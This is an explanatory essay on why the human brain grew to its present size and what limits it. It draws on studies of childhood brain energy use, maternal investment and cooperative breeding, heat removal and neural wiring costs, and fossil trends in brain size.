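*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. It combines PET scans, which show how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which show how much tissue there is. It then compares the brain's use with the whole body's energy needs.

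| Brain's share of the body's energy | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Resting metabolic rate, at birth | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Resting metabolic rate, at the childhood peak | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy needs, at birth | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Total daily energy needs, at the childhood peak | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, at 167 grams a day in boys and 146 in girls. By then the brain has almost finished growing. In Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, Christopher Kuzawa, the anthropologist who led the research, attributes the peak to surplus synapses, which children maintain while they are learning fast and later lose.

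Children also gain weight most slowly at about this age. Weight gain slows as the brain's energy use rises in early childhood, then speeds up until puberty as that energy use falls. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) concludes that humans evolved to grow slowly at this age to free up fuel for the brain.

In older estimates, the brain's share of resting metabolism was highest at birth. *The significance of the subplate* gives figures from the paediatrician Malcolm Holliday, who put the share at 87% in newborns and 44% at age five. The share would fall like this if every gram of brain used the same energy at every age, because the brain is largest relative to the body at birth. At about 3.75 kilocalories per gram, the 167 grams of glucose a boy's brain uses a day provide roughly 630 kilocalories. If that is 66% of his resting metabolism, the total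 is about 950. A brain of nearly adult size that used energy at the adult rate would need about 400 kilocalories, or 42% of the total, which is close to Holliday's figure for age five. The PET scans gave a higher share because they suggested that a young child's brain uses about twice as much glucose per gram as an adult's.

The 66% may be too high. PET scanners track a radioactive substitute for glucose, so researchers need a conversion factor to calculate how much glucose the brain uses. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations Do Not Support* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018) points out that the standard data on children relied on a factor of 0.42, while later work on adults found values of 0.65 to 0.85. Kuzawa's totals probably depend on the same 0.42 factor, because they imply about the same rate per gram as the standard data, and Harry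 Chugani, who led the team that collected those data, was one of Kuzawa's co-authors. Using 0.65 would reduce the boys' peak from 66% to about 43%.

The timing of the peak is more certain, because changing the factor by the same amount at every age would not move it. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain, which rises and falls with glucose use, and found a peak at 5.6 years. Body mass index (weight divided by height squared) was lowest at 4.9 years. But among the 42 children analyzed, those with more blood flow than usual for their age were not thinner. The sample was small and the team measured each child only once, so this is weak evidence against a trade-off. Still, the fact that average blood flow and average body mass index move in opposite directions with age doesn't show that one causes the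 other.

Slower growth must save energy mostly by giving the child a smaller body to maintain, because building new tissue takes little energy. A five-year-old gains about 2 kg a year, or 5 to 6 grams a day, and building that much tissue takes perhaps 20 or 30 kilocalories a day. In the simulations in *A model for brain life history evolution*, maintaining the brain takes more energy as it grows, which leaves less for building the body, and growth slows in childhood much as it does in real children.

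On Kuzawa's figures, a brain 10% larger would use about 60 more kilocalories a day at age five, or 4% of the child's total energy use. That is a small amount of food, but a parent has to provide it every day for years, often while feeding other children.

### The gray ceiling

A large brain takes longer to grow, and in mammals the mother supplies most of the energy for it. Barton and Capellini, in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, found that species whose brains grow more before birth have longer pregnancies, and species whose brains grow more after birth nurse their young for longer. Longer pregnancies and longer nursing both increase the time between births.

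Larger-brained species live longer, but not by enough to make up for breeding later and more slowly. According to *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025), a primate species whose relative brain size is one standard deviation larger tends to have its first birth 0.6 standard deviations later, a yearly birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower and a maximum lifespan only 0.2 standard deviations longer.

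Suppose that a population is just replacing itself, so that every mother has on average two children who survive to breed:

births needed per mother = 2 ÷ share of children who survive to breed

years from first to last birth = (births needed − 1) × interbirth interval

Aiello gives an average interbirth interval of 2,013 days (about 5.5 years) for chimpanzees and 1,114 days (about 3.05 years) for humans. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, report that 35% of wild chimpanzees and 60% of hunter-gatherer children survive to age 15, and that chimpanzees first give birth about five years earlier than humans. The table uses 14 as the age at first birth for chimpanzees and 19 for humans.

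| Population | First birth (age) | Interbirth interval (years) | Survive to breed | Births needed | Mother's age at the last of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 14 | 5.5 | 35% | 5.7 | 40 |
| Apes that mature five years later | 19 | 5.5 | 35% | 5.7 | 45 |
| Late-maturing apes with longer intervals | 19 | 7 | 35% | 5.7 | 52 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 19 | 3.05 | 60% | 3.3 | 26 |
| Hunter-gatherers with a chimpanzee's intervals | 19 | 5.5 | 60% | 3.3 | 32 |
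| Hunter-gatherers with a chimpanzee's survival | 19 | 3.05 | 35% | 5.7 | 33 |

The apes in the third row could not replace themselves, because mothers would still need to be giving birth at 52. On these figures, even the chimpanzees in the first row would be declining in number, because fewer than 10% of wild chimpanzees live to 40. A population that lasts must have better survival than this, at least in most years, but the calculation shows that apes could not breed much more slowly and still replace themselves.

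Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik use the term "gray ceiling" for the brain size at which an ape-like population would reproduce too slowly to replace itself. They compared living primates and found that the maximum rate of population growth, the rate in ideal conditions, falls as brain size increases. Extending the trend to an ape-like hominin gave a ceiling of about 600 to 700 cc, an estimate they call tentative in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*. They describe the danger more as a failure to recover than as a steady decline, since a population that can barely grow in good years may not survive a bad one.

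The estimate depends on a trend across living species, which a particular lineage need not follow. The estimated ceiling is close to the average brain size of *Homo habilis*, 609 cc, and later members of the genus had brains well above it. If the estimate is roughly right, hominins must have stopped breeding like apes around the time of *Homo habilis*.

### Help with the children

If others help to feed her children, a mother can wean each one before it can find its own food, and so she can become pregnant again sooner. Biologists use the term cooperative breeding for rearing young with regular help from individuals other than the mother. Helpers can both shorten the intervals between births and improve survival, and the last two rows of the table show that either change alone would have been enough to move a population well away from the ceiling.

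Isler and van Schaik found that species with more of this help have larger brains among placental mammals overall, and also within the carnivores and the rodents. Among nonhuman primates, however, species with helpers have more young and smaller brains than species whose mothers raise their young alone. Isler and van Schaik suggest that this is because the helpers mostly carry infants instead of feeding them, and because much of a monkey's brain growth happens in the womb, where helpers can do little. That may be right, but the primates whose childcare is most like ours still don't fit the general rule. Human helpers, by contrast, provide food, and human brains grow mostly after birth.

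How the help began is uncertain. Isler and van Schaik favour meat-sharing as the explanation. A few hunters could not finish a large carcass in one sitting, so they would have shared it, and some would have reached pregnant or nursing females and their young. Cut marks on the bones of large animals show that hominins were eating meat by about 2.5 million years ago, before the first skulls that clearly exceed the ceiling, but they don't show who got the meat.

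### The *Homo erectus* mother

In 2002, Aiello and her colleague Cathy Key calculated what a child would have cost a *Homo erectus* mother. Aiello has since redone the calculation using measurements made with doubly labelled water. *Homo erectus* females weighed about 52 kg, compared with 29 kg for *Australopithecus afarensis*, so they needed more food every day whatever their brains were doing. Each row of the table covers the time from one birth to the next:

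| Mother | Breeding schedule | Total energy the mother uses (kilocalories) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | chimpanzee | 2.78 million |
| *Homo erectus* | chimpanzee | 3.94 million |
| *Homo erectus* | human | 2.37 million |

On a human schedule, the larger mother uses less energy per child than the smaller one. The main difference is nursing, which lasts 764 days in humans and 1,464 in chimpanzees. Aiello's new figures for pregnancy and milk are much lower than the old ones, but they don't change her 2002 conclusion that *Homo erectus* had a lot to gain from the human schedule.

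The energy saving from a shorter interval between births is smaller than it looks, because the totals include all the energy the mother uses to keep herself alive, and a shorter interval has fewer days in it. Pregnancy and milk alone take about 338,000 kilocalories per child for *Homo erectus* on a human schedule and 297,000 for *Australopithecus afarensis*. Spread over the interval, that is 304 kilocalories a day for *H. erectus* and 148 for *A. afarensis*. The totals also leave out what the child eats after weaning. Children on the human schedule still need a lot of energy, but much of it comes from whoever feeds them after weaning instead of from the mother's body, and the next child arrives sooner.

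No fossil shows when this schedule began. Teeth record how fast a child grew, and they suggest that australopiths and early *Homo* grew up at about the same pace as apes. The full human pattern appears only in *Homo sapiens*. Aiello thinks the change was gradual and had already begun in *Homo erectus*.

### Grandmothers

The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and others have argued that the most important helpers were grandmothers. As African habitats dried, hominins came to rely on foods such as deeply buried tubers, which a newly weaned child can't dig up. A woman past childbearing age could dig enough for herself and her grandchildren, which let her daughter wean early and have another baby. Women who stayed strong into old age would have had more grandchildren, so longer lives would have spread.

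Human lives fit this account well. According to Kaplan and Robson, hunter-gatherer women spend more than a third of their adult lives past childbearing, while very few female chimpanzees live past their childbearing years. Among the Hiwi, foragers in Venezuela, women reach their best rate of root-digging only at 35 to 45.

In the grandmother hypothesis, long lives evolved before large brains. Animals that can expect to live longer tend to mature later, and slow development produces a larger brain. The large brain is partly a by-product of a long life, so the process can start without any special benefit from intelligence. Isler and van Schaik's account also includes help from older women, but they treat that help as a way to support a large brain that was already useful. Evidence of early weaning and long-lived women fits both accounts.

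### Sharks, birds and mammals

If the energy parents can provide limits brain size, the effect should appear well beyond primates. In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) looked for it across all the main groups of vertebrates. They compared newborn size with adult brain size in 2,580 species, and body temperature with brain size in 1,059. Their statistical models allowed for adult body size and for the similarity of closely related species.

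They began by checking whether parents who do more for their eggs have larger young. They ranked species by whether the parents abandon the eggs, guard them, carry them or feed the embryos. More care went with larger newborns in sharks and their relatives, in bony fish and in amphibians, but not in reptiles. (Nearly all birds and mammals are at the top of the scale, so there was little variation to test.)

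Among birds, mammals and the shark group, species with larger newborns also had larger adult brains. The link was absent in the cold-blooded groups wherever parents abandon their eggs. Most sharks are cold-blooded, yet their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. About half of the species in the shark group feed their embryos.

Body temperature had a separate effect. When an animal is cold, its metabolism slows, but its brain's energy use falls much less, so the brain takes a larger share of the total. The brain also works less well in the cold. Song and colleagues found that warmth and parental investment reinforce each other's effect on brain size. In animals of average body temperature, an increase of one standard deviation in newborn size was associated with a brain 0.23 standard deviations larger. The difference was 0.34 in animals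 one standard deviation warmer and 0.12 in animals one standard deviation cooler.

Song and colleagues tested whether body temperature stands in for metabolic rate, since warm animals burn more energy. In 177 birds and 240 mammals, they found that resting metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size once they took the other factors into account. This conflicts with Isler and van Schaik's earlier finding that metabolic rate could account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates. The earlier comparison did not adjust for body temperature.

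The study explains why mammals have larger brains than frogs much better than it explains why humans have larger brains than chimpanzees. Human bodies are no warmer than those of other apes. Our newborns are larger, which fits the study's explanation, but the analysis left out parental care after birth because there were too few data, and that care is most of what human parents invest. Birds provide some evidence that it matters. Species that feed their chicks have larger brains than species that don't, and among those that do, species that feed their chicks for longer have larger brains.

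### Do large-brained infants survive better?

In long-term records of wild females from 18 primate species, Song and van Schaik found that larger-brained species lose fewer of their young before breeding age, even though they mature later and so have more years in which to die. After allowing for body size, they found that when relative brain size was one standard deviation larger, survival to first breeding was about 0.77 standard deviations higher. The difference was already visible in the first year, long before the young could have survived by their own intelligence. Song and van Schaik think that large-brained parents are better at protecting and feeding their infants.

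Another possibility is that slow-breeding mothers take fewer risks. An infant that loses its mother often dies, so selection favours mothers who stay alive, even if they then have fewer young. Infant survival would then improve for reasons unrelated to brain size. Song and van Schaik tested this by adding each species' maximum lifespan to the analysis. Brain size still predicted infant survival, and lifespan did not. But many of the lifespans came from zoos, and 18 species are too few to separate such closely linked traits.

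Better survival makes the gray ceiling less rigid. Saving more infants can increase the number that live to breed, though it can't raise the maximum growth rate that Isler and van Schaik used, because that rate already assumes no deaths. A large-brained population would still recover slowly from disasters, but it might suffer fewer of them.

Modern humans seem to be far below the brain size at which mothers would have too few surviving children to maintain the population. Hadza women have 6.2 children on average. If 60% survive, that is 3.7 per mother, and about two would be enough to keep the population steady. If larger brains lengthened the interval between births by 10%, the average would fall to about 5.7 births and 3.4 survivors, and the population could still grow fast. Such growth can't have continued for long in prehistory, so bad periods must have wiped out most of the gains.

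Natural selection also depends on how many surviving children a woman has relative to other women. If others had 6.2 children and 60% survived, a woman who had 5.7 would need about 65% of hers to survive to leave as many descendants. Selection could therefore stop favouring larger brains long before they threatened the whole population.

### Time to learn

Kaplan and Robson explain the long childhood by what children gain from it. They treat the brain as an investment that takes a lot of resources early in life and brings returns decades later. Chimpanzees get about 95% of their calories from food they can simply pick by hand. Hunter-gatherers get about 8% that way, 60% from hunting and 32% from food they have to dig up, crack open or detoxify. Hunting and extracting food take a long time to learn, and a hunter brings in four times as many calories per hour at 35 as at 20.

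| | Chimpanzees | Hunter-gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lifetime food eaten by age 15 | 43% | 22% |
| Share of lifetime food produced by age 15 | 40% | 4% |
| Largest daily surplus (kilocalories) | 250 (females) | 1,750 |
| Further years of life expected at age 15 | 15 | 38 |

Humans eat more than they produce for about 20 years, and their surplus peaks at about 45. If humans died as early as chimpanzees, the average person would eat more over a lifetime than he or she produced. A slow-learning brain is therefore affordable only with a long life, and Kaplan and Robson argue that the two evolved together. In their mathematical model, with a population of constant size, the best brain size is the one where:

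cost of growing slightly more brain = chance of surviving infancy × extra food it brings over a lifetime

The model counts the extra food only for the years a person is alive to gather it, and subtracts the energy used to stay alive. When learning becomes more important, the best brain size and the energy used for survival both increase. The model also assumes that each addition to the brain takes more energy than the last and brings in less food, so brain growth always stops at some point.

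Evidence from other primates is mixed. Across 91 species, those that range over larger areas had larger brains, as the theory predicts. Those that eat more fruit did not, although Kaplan and Robson had expected eating fruit to require more knowledge. The hunting figures are also a problem for the theory, because if hunters improve most between 20 and 35, they do much of their learning after childhood. A long life clearly helps people learn such a skill, but the reason for growing up so slowly is less obvious.

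The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed in 2016 that caring for infants made intelligence so valuable. In their model, helpless infants need intelligent parents, who need large brains. Babies with larger brains must be born earlier to fit through the birth canal, which makes them even more helpless, and this cycle can drive intelligence rapidly upward. Piantadosi and Kidd also found that primates whose infants take longer to become independent tend to be more intelligent as adults, but the same pattern could arise if large brains take longer to build. The idea that larger brains force earlier birth is also doubtful, since human newborns are only slightly less developed than those of other great apes.

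These explanations make different predictions:

| Why childhood is long | What should be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The brain leaves little energy for growth | Children grow most slowly when the brain uses most | True of averages, but not shown in individual children |
| Grandmothers made longer lives worthwhile | Women live long past childbearing and wean children who can't yet feed themselves | True, but it also fits other accounts of shared care |
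| Skills take years to learn | Food production keeps improving well into adulthood | True, especially of hunting |
| Helpless infants need clever parents | Infant helplessness predicts adult intelligence better than most other traits do | True across primates, but the cause could run the other way |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Kuzawa thinks the energy and learning explanations are linked, because the synapses that make a five-year-old's brain use so much energy are there for learning.

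These explanations differ more about what would stop brains from getting larger. If energy for children was the limit, more food or more helpers should have allowed larger brains, unless parents used the surplus to have more children, as many farmers seem to have done. If learning was the reason for a large brain, growth should have stopped when a larger brain no longer brought in enough extra food to make up for the energy it required. Piantadosi and Kidd's cycle would continue until something outside it intervened, such as too many infants dying because they were born too early.

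## Do heat and slow nerve signals limit brain size?

A larger brain produces more heat, and its nerve signals have farther to travel. Blood removes the heat so efficiently that overheating probably didn't stop human brains from growing larger. Distance is a harder problem, because wiring takes up a greater share of a larger brain. Even so, in models that predict a size limit, that limit is about twice the present human brain size or more.

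### How blood cools the brain

Very little of the brain's roughly 20 watts of heat escapes through the skull. *Thermal Regulation of the Brain* notes that the outside temperature doesn't affect tissue more than 2 or 3 cm below the brain's surface unless it also changes the temperature of the blood. Blood removes most of the heat, entering the brain slightly cooler than the tissue and leaving slightly warmer than it entered.

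About 750 ml of blood flows through the brain every minute, or 15% of what the heart pumps at rest, according to *Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles*. Twenty watts is 1,200 joules a minute, and it takes about 4,200 joules to warm a litre of blood by 1 °C. So the blood warms by:

1,200 joules ÷ (0.75 litres × 4,200 joules per litre per °C) = about 0.4 °C

The physiologist George Brengelmann got the same figure from the brain's oxygen use, in a commentary published with Falk (1990), *Brain evolution in Homo*. The figure is consistent with the measured difference of 0.3 to 0.5 °C between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it, given in Ito and Shibasaki (2026), *Cerebrovascular regulation during heat stress*.

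A brain twice the size would produce twice the heat, but with twice the blood flow the difference would still be 0.4 °C. This works because fine blood vessels run all through the brain. Brengelmann cites research showing that blood reaches the temperature of the surrounding tissue by the time it enters arteries less than 0.1 mm wide. A solid lump that lost heat only through its surface would get hotter if its volume and heat production doubled, because its surface would grow by only 59%.

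A brain 10% larger would need about 75 ml more blood a minute, or 1.5% of the heart's resting output. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply a larger brain. He cites a theoretical estimate that heat and energy supply alone would not limit the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

The rest of the body would then have to shed another 2 watts of heat. By Brengelmann's figures, a runner with enough to drink can lose about 1,200 kilocalories an hour by sweating, or roughly 1,400 watts.

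### When the blood is already hot

The calculation assumes that blood flow keeps up with the heat and that the blood arrives cool. Either assumption may fail in hot weather or during hard exercise. Ito and Shibasaki report that blood flow to the brain falls by 10 to 15% for each 1 °C rise in core body temperature. Overheated people breathe harder, and the resulting loss of carbon dioxide narrows the brain's blood vessels. The brain's metabolism also speeds up by about 20% when the body is 2 °C too warm.

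If a person's core temperature rose by 2 °C while their brain produced 20% more heat and received a quarter less blood, the temperature difference between blood entering and leaving the brain would grow from 0.4 to about 0.6 °C. That increase is much smaller than the 2 °C rise in the temperature of the incoming blood. The main danger to the brain therefore comes from the body overheating, which would endanger a smaller brain too.

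Exercise has a similar effect. In the first minutes of cycling, the muscles warm the blood so fast that the temperature difference between blood entering and leaving the brain shrinks from 0.33 to about 0.1 °C, according to *Thermoregulatory responses in exercising rats*, which also covers research on humans. If the exercise continues in extreme heat, blood flow to the brain falls by about 20% and heat removal by about 30%, so heat builds up in the brain (*Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans*).

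Deep brain tissue has a slightly smaller margin before it overheats. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the centre of the brain is 0.5 to 0.6 °C warmer than the blood in monkeys, dogs, sheep and several other animals. It also notes that a change of 1 °C or less can alter how parts of the nervous system work.

Lasting brain damage seems to take more heat than researchers once thought. *Body water conservation through selective brain cooling by the carotid rete* describes goats whose brains stayed at 42.5 °C for an hour with no apparent harm, and says the gut is more vulnerable. Unlike humans, goats have a carotid rete, a network of small arteries where cooler blood from the nose cools the blood going to the brain. But mammals with a carotid rete don't always use it when hot, which is odd if its main purpose is to keep the brain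 from overheating.

### Falk's radiator

The anthropologist Dean Falk thought that heat had once limited the size of brains. Her idea came partly from her car mechanic, who said of the radiator, "The engine can only be as big as that can cool."

When a person lies down, blood leaves the head mainly through the jugular veins in the neck, but when the person stands, more of it drains through a network of veins around the spine. Falk argued that early hominins therefore had to change how blood drained from their heads when they began to walk upright, and found two solutions in their skulls. *Australopithecus afarensis* and the heavy-jawed "robust" australopiths had an enlarged channel at the back of the braincase. *Australopithecus africanus* and *Homo* relied more on emissary veins, small veins that pass through holes in the skull. These holes survive in fossils, and they become more common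 over time in the line that Falk believed led to living people.

The emissary veins may also cool the brain. The physiologist Michel Cabanac and a colleague had found that blood in two of these veins flows outward or hardly at all in cold people, but flows quickly inward in overheated people, from the scalp, where sweat has cooled it. Falk proposed that the growing network of veins removed a limit on brain size in the line leading to *Homo*, while the robust australopiths, which lacked it, kept small brains. She did not claim that the veins made larger brains useful.

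The commentaries published with Falk's paper raised several serious objections:

- Brengelmann doubted that the veins could carry enough blood, since most are only about a millimetre wide. They also empty into large channels that collect blood on its way out of the brain, so the cool blood arrives too late to do much good.
- Grover Krantz pointed out that a hominin foraging at midday would be both upright and hot. The veins would have to drain blood out of the head because of its posture and bring blood in because of the heat.
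- Andrew Whiten questioned the fossil evidence. The figure of 40% for one type of hole in *Australopithecus africanus* came from two skulls out of five. Eleven of 14 orangutans had the same hole, and 40% of *Homo erectus* skulls had neither of the two types that Falk counted.
- Christopher Dean suggested that larger skulls might have more holes simply because they contain more bone, which needs its own blood supply.

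Heiner Brinnel, who had worked with Cabanac, defended the cooling effect. He reported that cooling the head lowered eardrum temperature only in overheated people, whose blood was flowing inward. But researchers disagreed about whether eardrum temperature reflects brain temperature. *Verifying the physiological significance of the preference for low facial temperature* (2025) still describes cooled blood flowing from the face and scalp into the skull.

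Brengelmann's objection seems the most damaging. Blood can flow inward through these veins without cooling the brain by a useful amount, and nobody in the exchange showed that the cooling was large enough to matter. Even a strong correlation between the veins and brain size would not show which came first, since the veins could have spread because brains were growing.

### Standing up and losing hair

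The biologist Peter Wheeler, who later proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis with Aiello, thought that cooling the whole body mattered more. An upright animal exposes less of its body to the midday sun and more of it to the cooler, breezier air above the ground. Bare skin lets sweat evaporate freely. Wheeler argued that these changes let hominins forage longer in the heat and drink less water. They would also have kept the blood cool, which is mainly what the brain needs to avoid overheating.

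Upright walking came more than a million years before brains began their rapid growth, so it can't have caused that growth by itself. Wheeler agreed in his commentary on Falk, writing that better cooling would have removed an obstacle, but that brains would have grown only if something else favoured larger ones.

The hair on our heads seems to fit this account, even though it covers the part of the body nearest the brain, because it shields the scalp from the sun. In 2023 the anthropologist Tina Lasisi and her colleagues put wigs of human hair on a heated mannequin and shone lamps on it to imitate the sun. The hair reduced the heat that reached the scalp, and tightly curled hair reduced it most. Hair also slowed evaporation, but a scalp with hair needed less sweat than a bald one to offset the sun's heat.

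Scalp hair probably helps people in strong sun, and it may save water. The link to brain size is more speculative, because a mannequin has no blood flow, and in a living person the blood controls the temperature of all but the outermost brain tissue.

### Did hot climates favour smaller brains?

If heat limited brain size, brains should be larger in cold places and cold periods. In 1984 the anthropologist Kenneth Beals and his colleagues reported that populations from colder climates do have larger braincases on average. But people in cold climates also tend to have larger bodies, and a large, round head loses heat slowly, which is useful in the cold. Eiluned Pearce and Robin Dunbar suggested another explanation in 2011, after finding larger eye sockets in skulls from higher latitudes. They proposed that people there need larger eyes and more brain tissue for vision because the light is dimmer.

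In 2021 the archaeologist Manuel Will and his colleagues compared more than 300 fossils of *Homo* from the past million years with reconstructions of the climate each individual lived in. Temperature predicted body size well, with larger bodies in colder places. Brain size was instead linked to plant growth and long-term changes in rainfall, but these explained little of its variation.

By contrast, Jeff Stibel's 2023 study of 298 skulls from the past 50,000 years found that brains were smaller on average in warm periods than in cold ones. But people also took up farming and began to live in much larger groups during the most recent warm period, so we can't tell from the skulls whether temperature was the cause. Across vertebrates, animals with warmer bodies tend to have larger brains. The evidence that climate limited human brain size through heat is weak.

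### Why larger brains need more wiring

The brain's gray matter contains most of its cell bodies and short connections. White matter consists of longer fibres, many of them coated with myelin. In 2000 the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared the two in the cortex of 59 mammal species and found a regular pattern:

volume of white matter ∝ (volume of gray matter)^1.23

A cortex with twice the gray matter therefore has about 2.3 times the white matter. Zhang and Sejnowski explained this with geometry. They assumed that every square millimetre of cortex sends out a bundle of long fibres, and that all the bundles are equally thick. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the area of the cortex multiplied by the average length of the fibres. Fibre length increases with the cube root of gray matter volume, which is a power of 0.33. Area increases with gray matter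 volume to the power of about 0.90, because a larger cortex is also slightly thicker. Adding the two powers gives 1.23.

Hofman's figures for monkeys, apes and humans show how the share of white matter rises with brain size. The last two rows extend the trend to primates that don't exist:

| Brain | White matter as a share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Pygmy marmoset | 9% |
| Monkey with a brain of 100 cc | 22% |
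| Human | about 35% |
| Hypothetical primate, 3,000 cc | 49% |
| Hypothetical primate, 10,000 cc | about 65% |

If a human brain grew by 10% along this trend, white matter's share would rise from 35% to about 36%, and the rest of the brain would grow by only 8.6%. If the brain doubled in size, the part that isn't white matter would grow by about 80%.

Even with this much wiring, a larger brain is less well connected than a smaller one. If each of 10 groups of neurons sends a fibre to every other group, they need 90 fibres, while 20 groups need 380. Large brains instead connect each group to a smaller share of the others. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, a Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this is why larger brains have more specialised areas and why the left and right halves do different work. Keeping related neurons close together reduces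 the need for long fibres.

Some long nerve fibres seem worth the space they take up. In a study of 29 people described in Scientific American, those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. The study was small and doesn't show that the connections caused the better memory.

### Faster signals take thicker fibres

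Longer fibres also delay signals. A thicker fibre carries them faster, but doubling its width doubles the energy it uses and raises its speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed would require a fibre four times as wide, with 16 times the volume. Widening a fibre coated with myelin increases speed much more, because its speed rises roughly in proportion to its width.

Hofman cites research showing that the fastest fibres in mammals carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Thin, uncoated fibres are far slower. At half a metre per second, a signal would take 300 milliseconds to cover 15 cm.

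An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, more than three times as much as a human's. If it had the same shape, it would be about 1.5 times as long. With fibres of the same speed, a signal that takes 5 milliseconds in a human brain would take 7.5, and one that takes 300 milliseconds would take 450. Uncoated fibres would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the travel times the same. Elephants evidently manage with such delays, so slow signals don't make a large brain impossible, but they may make the extra tissue less useful, especially for tasks that require distant areas to exchange signals many times.

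A human brain 10% larger would be only about 3% longer. A 5-millisecond trip would take less than 0.2 milliseconds more.

### Why neurons can't keep shrinking

Smaller neurons with thinner fibres would shorten the distances and leave room for more cells. According to Scientific American, fibres can't become much thinner because of the channels that let sodium into a neuron. These channels are protein valves so small that the random jostling of molecules sometimes opens them. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open.

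One valve opening by accident makes no difference in a thick nerve fibre, because many others stay shut. Thin fibres have fewer valves, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal in fibres about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that fibres in the cortex are close to the physical limit on how thin they can be.

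This limit applies to the width of the fibres, so it doesn't determine how many neurons can fit in a brain. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly change. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, reports that doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only 60% more neurons, while doubling a primate's roughly doubles the number. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kg. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and his colleagues found that parrots and crows have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Mammals may be unable to evolve brains like those of birds, but the comparison shows that evolution can pack neurons more densely than it has in ours.

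### Costs outside the brain, losses inside it

The food, birth and childcare needed for a larger brain burden the rest of the body or other people, while wiring and signal delays reduce what the added tissue can do. A second kilogram of brain would need at least as much food as the first but would add less ability.

A 1995 model cited by Hofman estimates that the human brain processes 20 to 30% less information than the best possible brain of its type, which would be about twice as large. On those figures, doubling the brain's size would improve its performance by only 25 to 43%, and any further growth would reduce performance.

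Two other estimates of the best size are also far above the human average of about 1,350 cc. One, based on how tightly the cortex can fold before its fibres run out of room, gives 2,800 cc. Hofman's own model gives about 3,500 cc, the size at which the parts of the brain beneath the cortex would be largest. In a bigger brain, the cortex and its wiring would begin to crowd those parts out. Hofman assumes that processing power is greatest at this point. All three estimates also depend on extending current trends or designs to hypothetical brains. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects each addition to become "less and less worthwhile".

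None of these effects has been shown to have stopped human brains from growing. The case for wiring is the strongest, because across many species white matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains, and some loss of benefit from added size is hard to avoid. Signal delay and noise in thin fibres are real too, but it is unknown how much they would affect the usefulness of a slightly larger human brain. Heat is a less likely limit, except perhaps for people working hard in hot places, and Falk's explanation based on veins is the least convincing.

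The anthropologist Holly Smith suggested in her commentary on Falk that several constraints might have acted together. This is more plausible if wiring makes each increase in brain size less useful than the last, because needing slightly more food or a slightly longer childhood could then eventually outweigh the benefit of a larger brain.

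## When did human brains stop growing?

Human brains stopped growing sometime in the past 300,000 years. The earliest *Homo sapiens* already had brains at least as large as ours, and average brain size has since stayed level or fallen. Well-dated skulls are scarce, so researchers still argue about when growth ended and whether brains have shrunk since.

### Gradual growth or jumps?

Average brain size can rise because brains gradually get larger within each species, or because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated these two effects using 285 skulls from about 20 hominin species.

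The researchers split each skull's age into two numbers, the average age for its species and the skull's difference from that average. If a species' skulls average 200,000 years old, one from 150,000 years ago counts as 50,000 years later than average. They split body mass the same way, then used a statistical model to estimate how brain size changed with each of the four numbers. Many fossils have uncertain dates, body weights or species, so they ran the model on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. They accepted an effect only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of the runs.

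Within a species, later skulls held larger brains than earlier ones. Differences in brain size between species were related to body mass rather than time. Brain size also increased faster within later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. These results are evidence against the older view that brain size stayed the same for long periods and jumped when new species appeared.

The results on body mass are weaker. Later species were generally heavier, and 20 species are too few to separate the effects of time and weight cleanly. The team had no body weight for 184 of the skulls, so they assigned each one a random weight from the range for similar fossils, which would hide much of any link between brain and body size within a species.

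Slow growth within many species fits a shifting balance of benefits and drawbacks, in which a slightly larger brain repeatedly became worthwhile. A few leaps in brain size would have been easier to explain by a few events, such as the first use of fire, that removed a limit on growth.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a less even pattern. He combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils, averaged their brain sizes over 100,000-year intervals, and tested in which periods the change differed from random change.

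| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | level |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | rising |
| 1.5 million to 700,000 | level |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | rising |
| Since then | slightly falling |

*Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, still uses these phases. Their boundaries are imprecise, and the second plateau could have ended anywhere between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago. Gingerich pooled the species and did not adjust for body size, which may be why his results differ from Püschel's.

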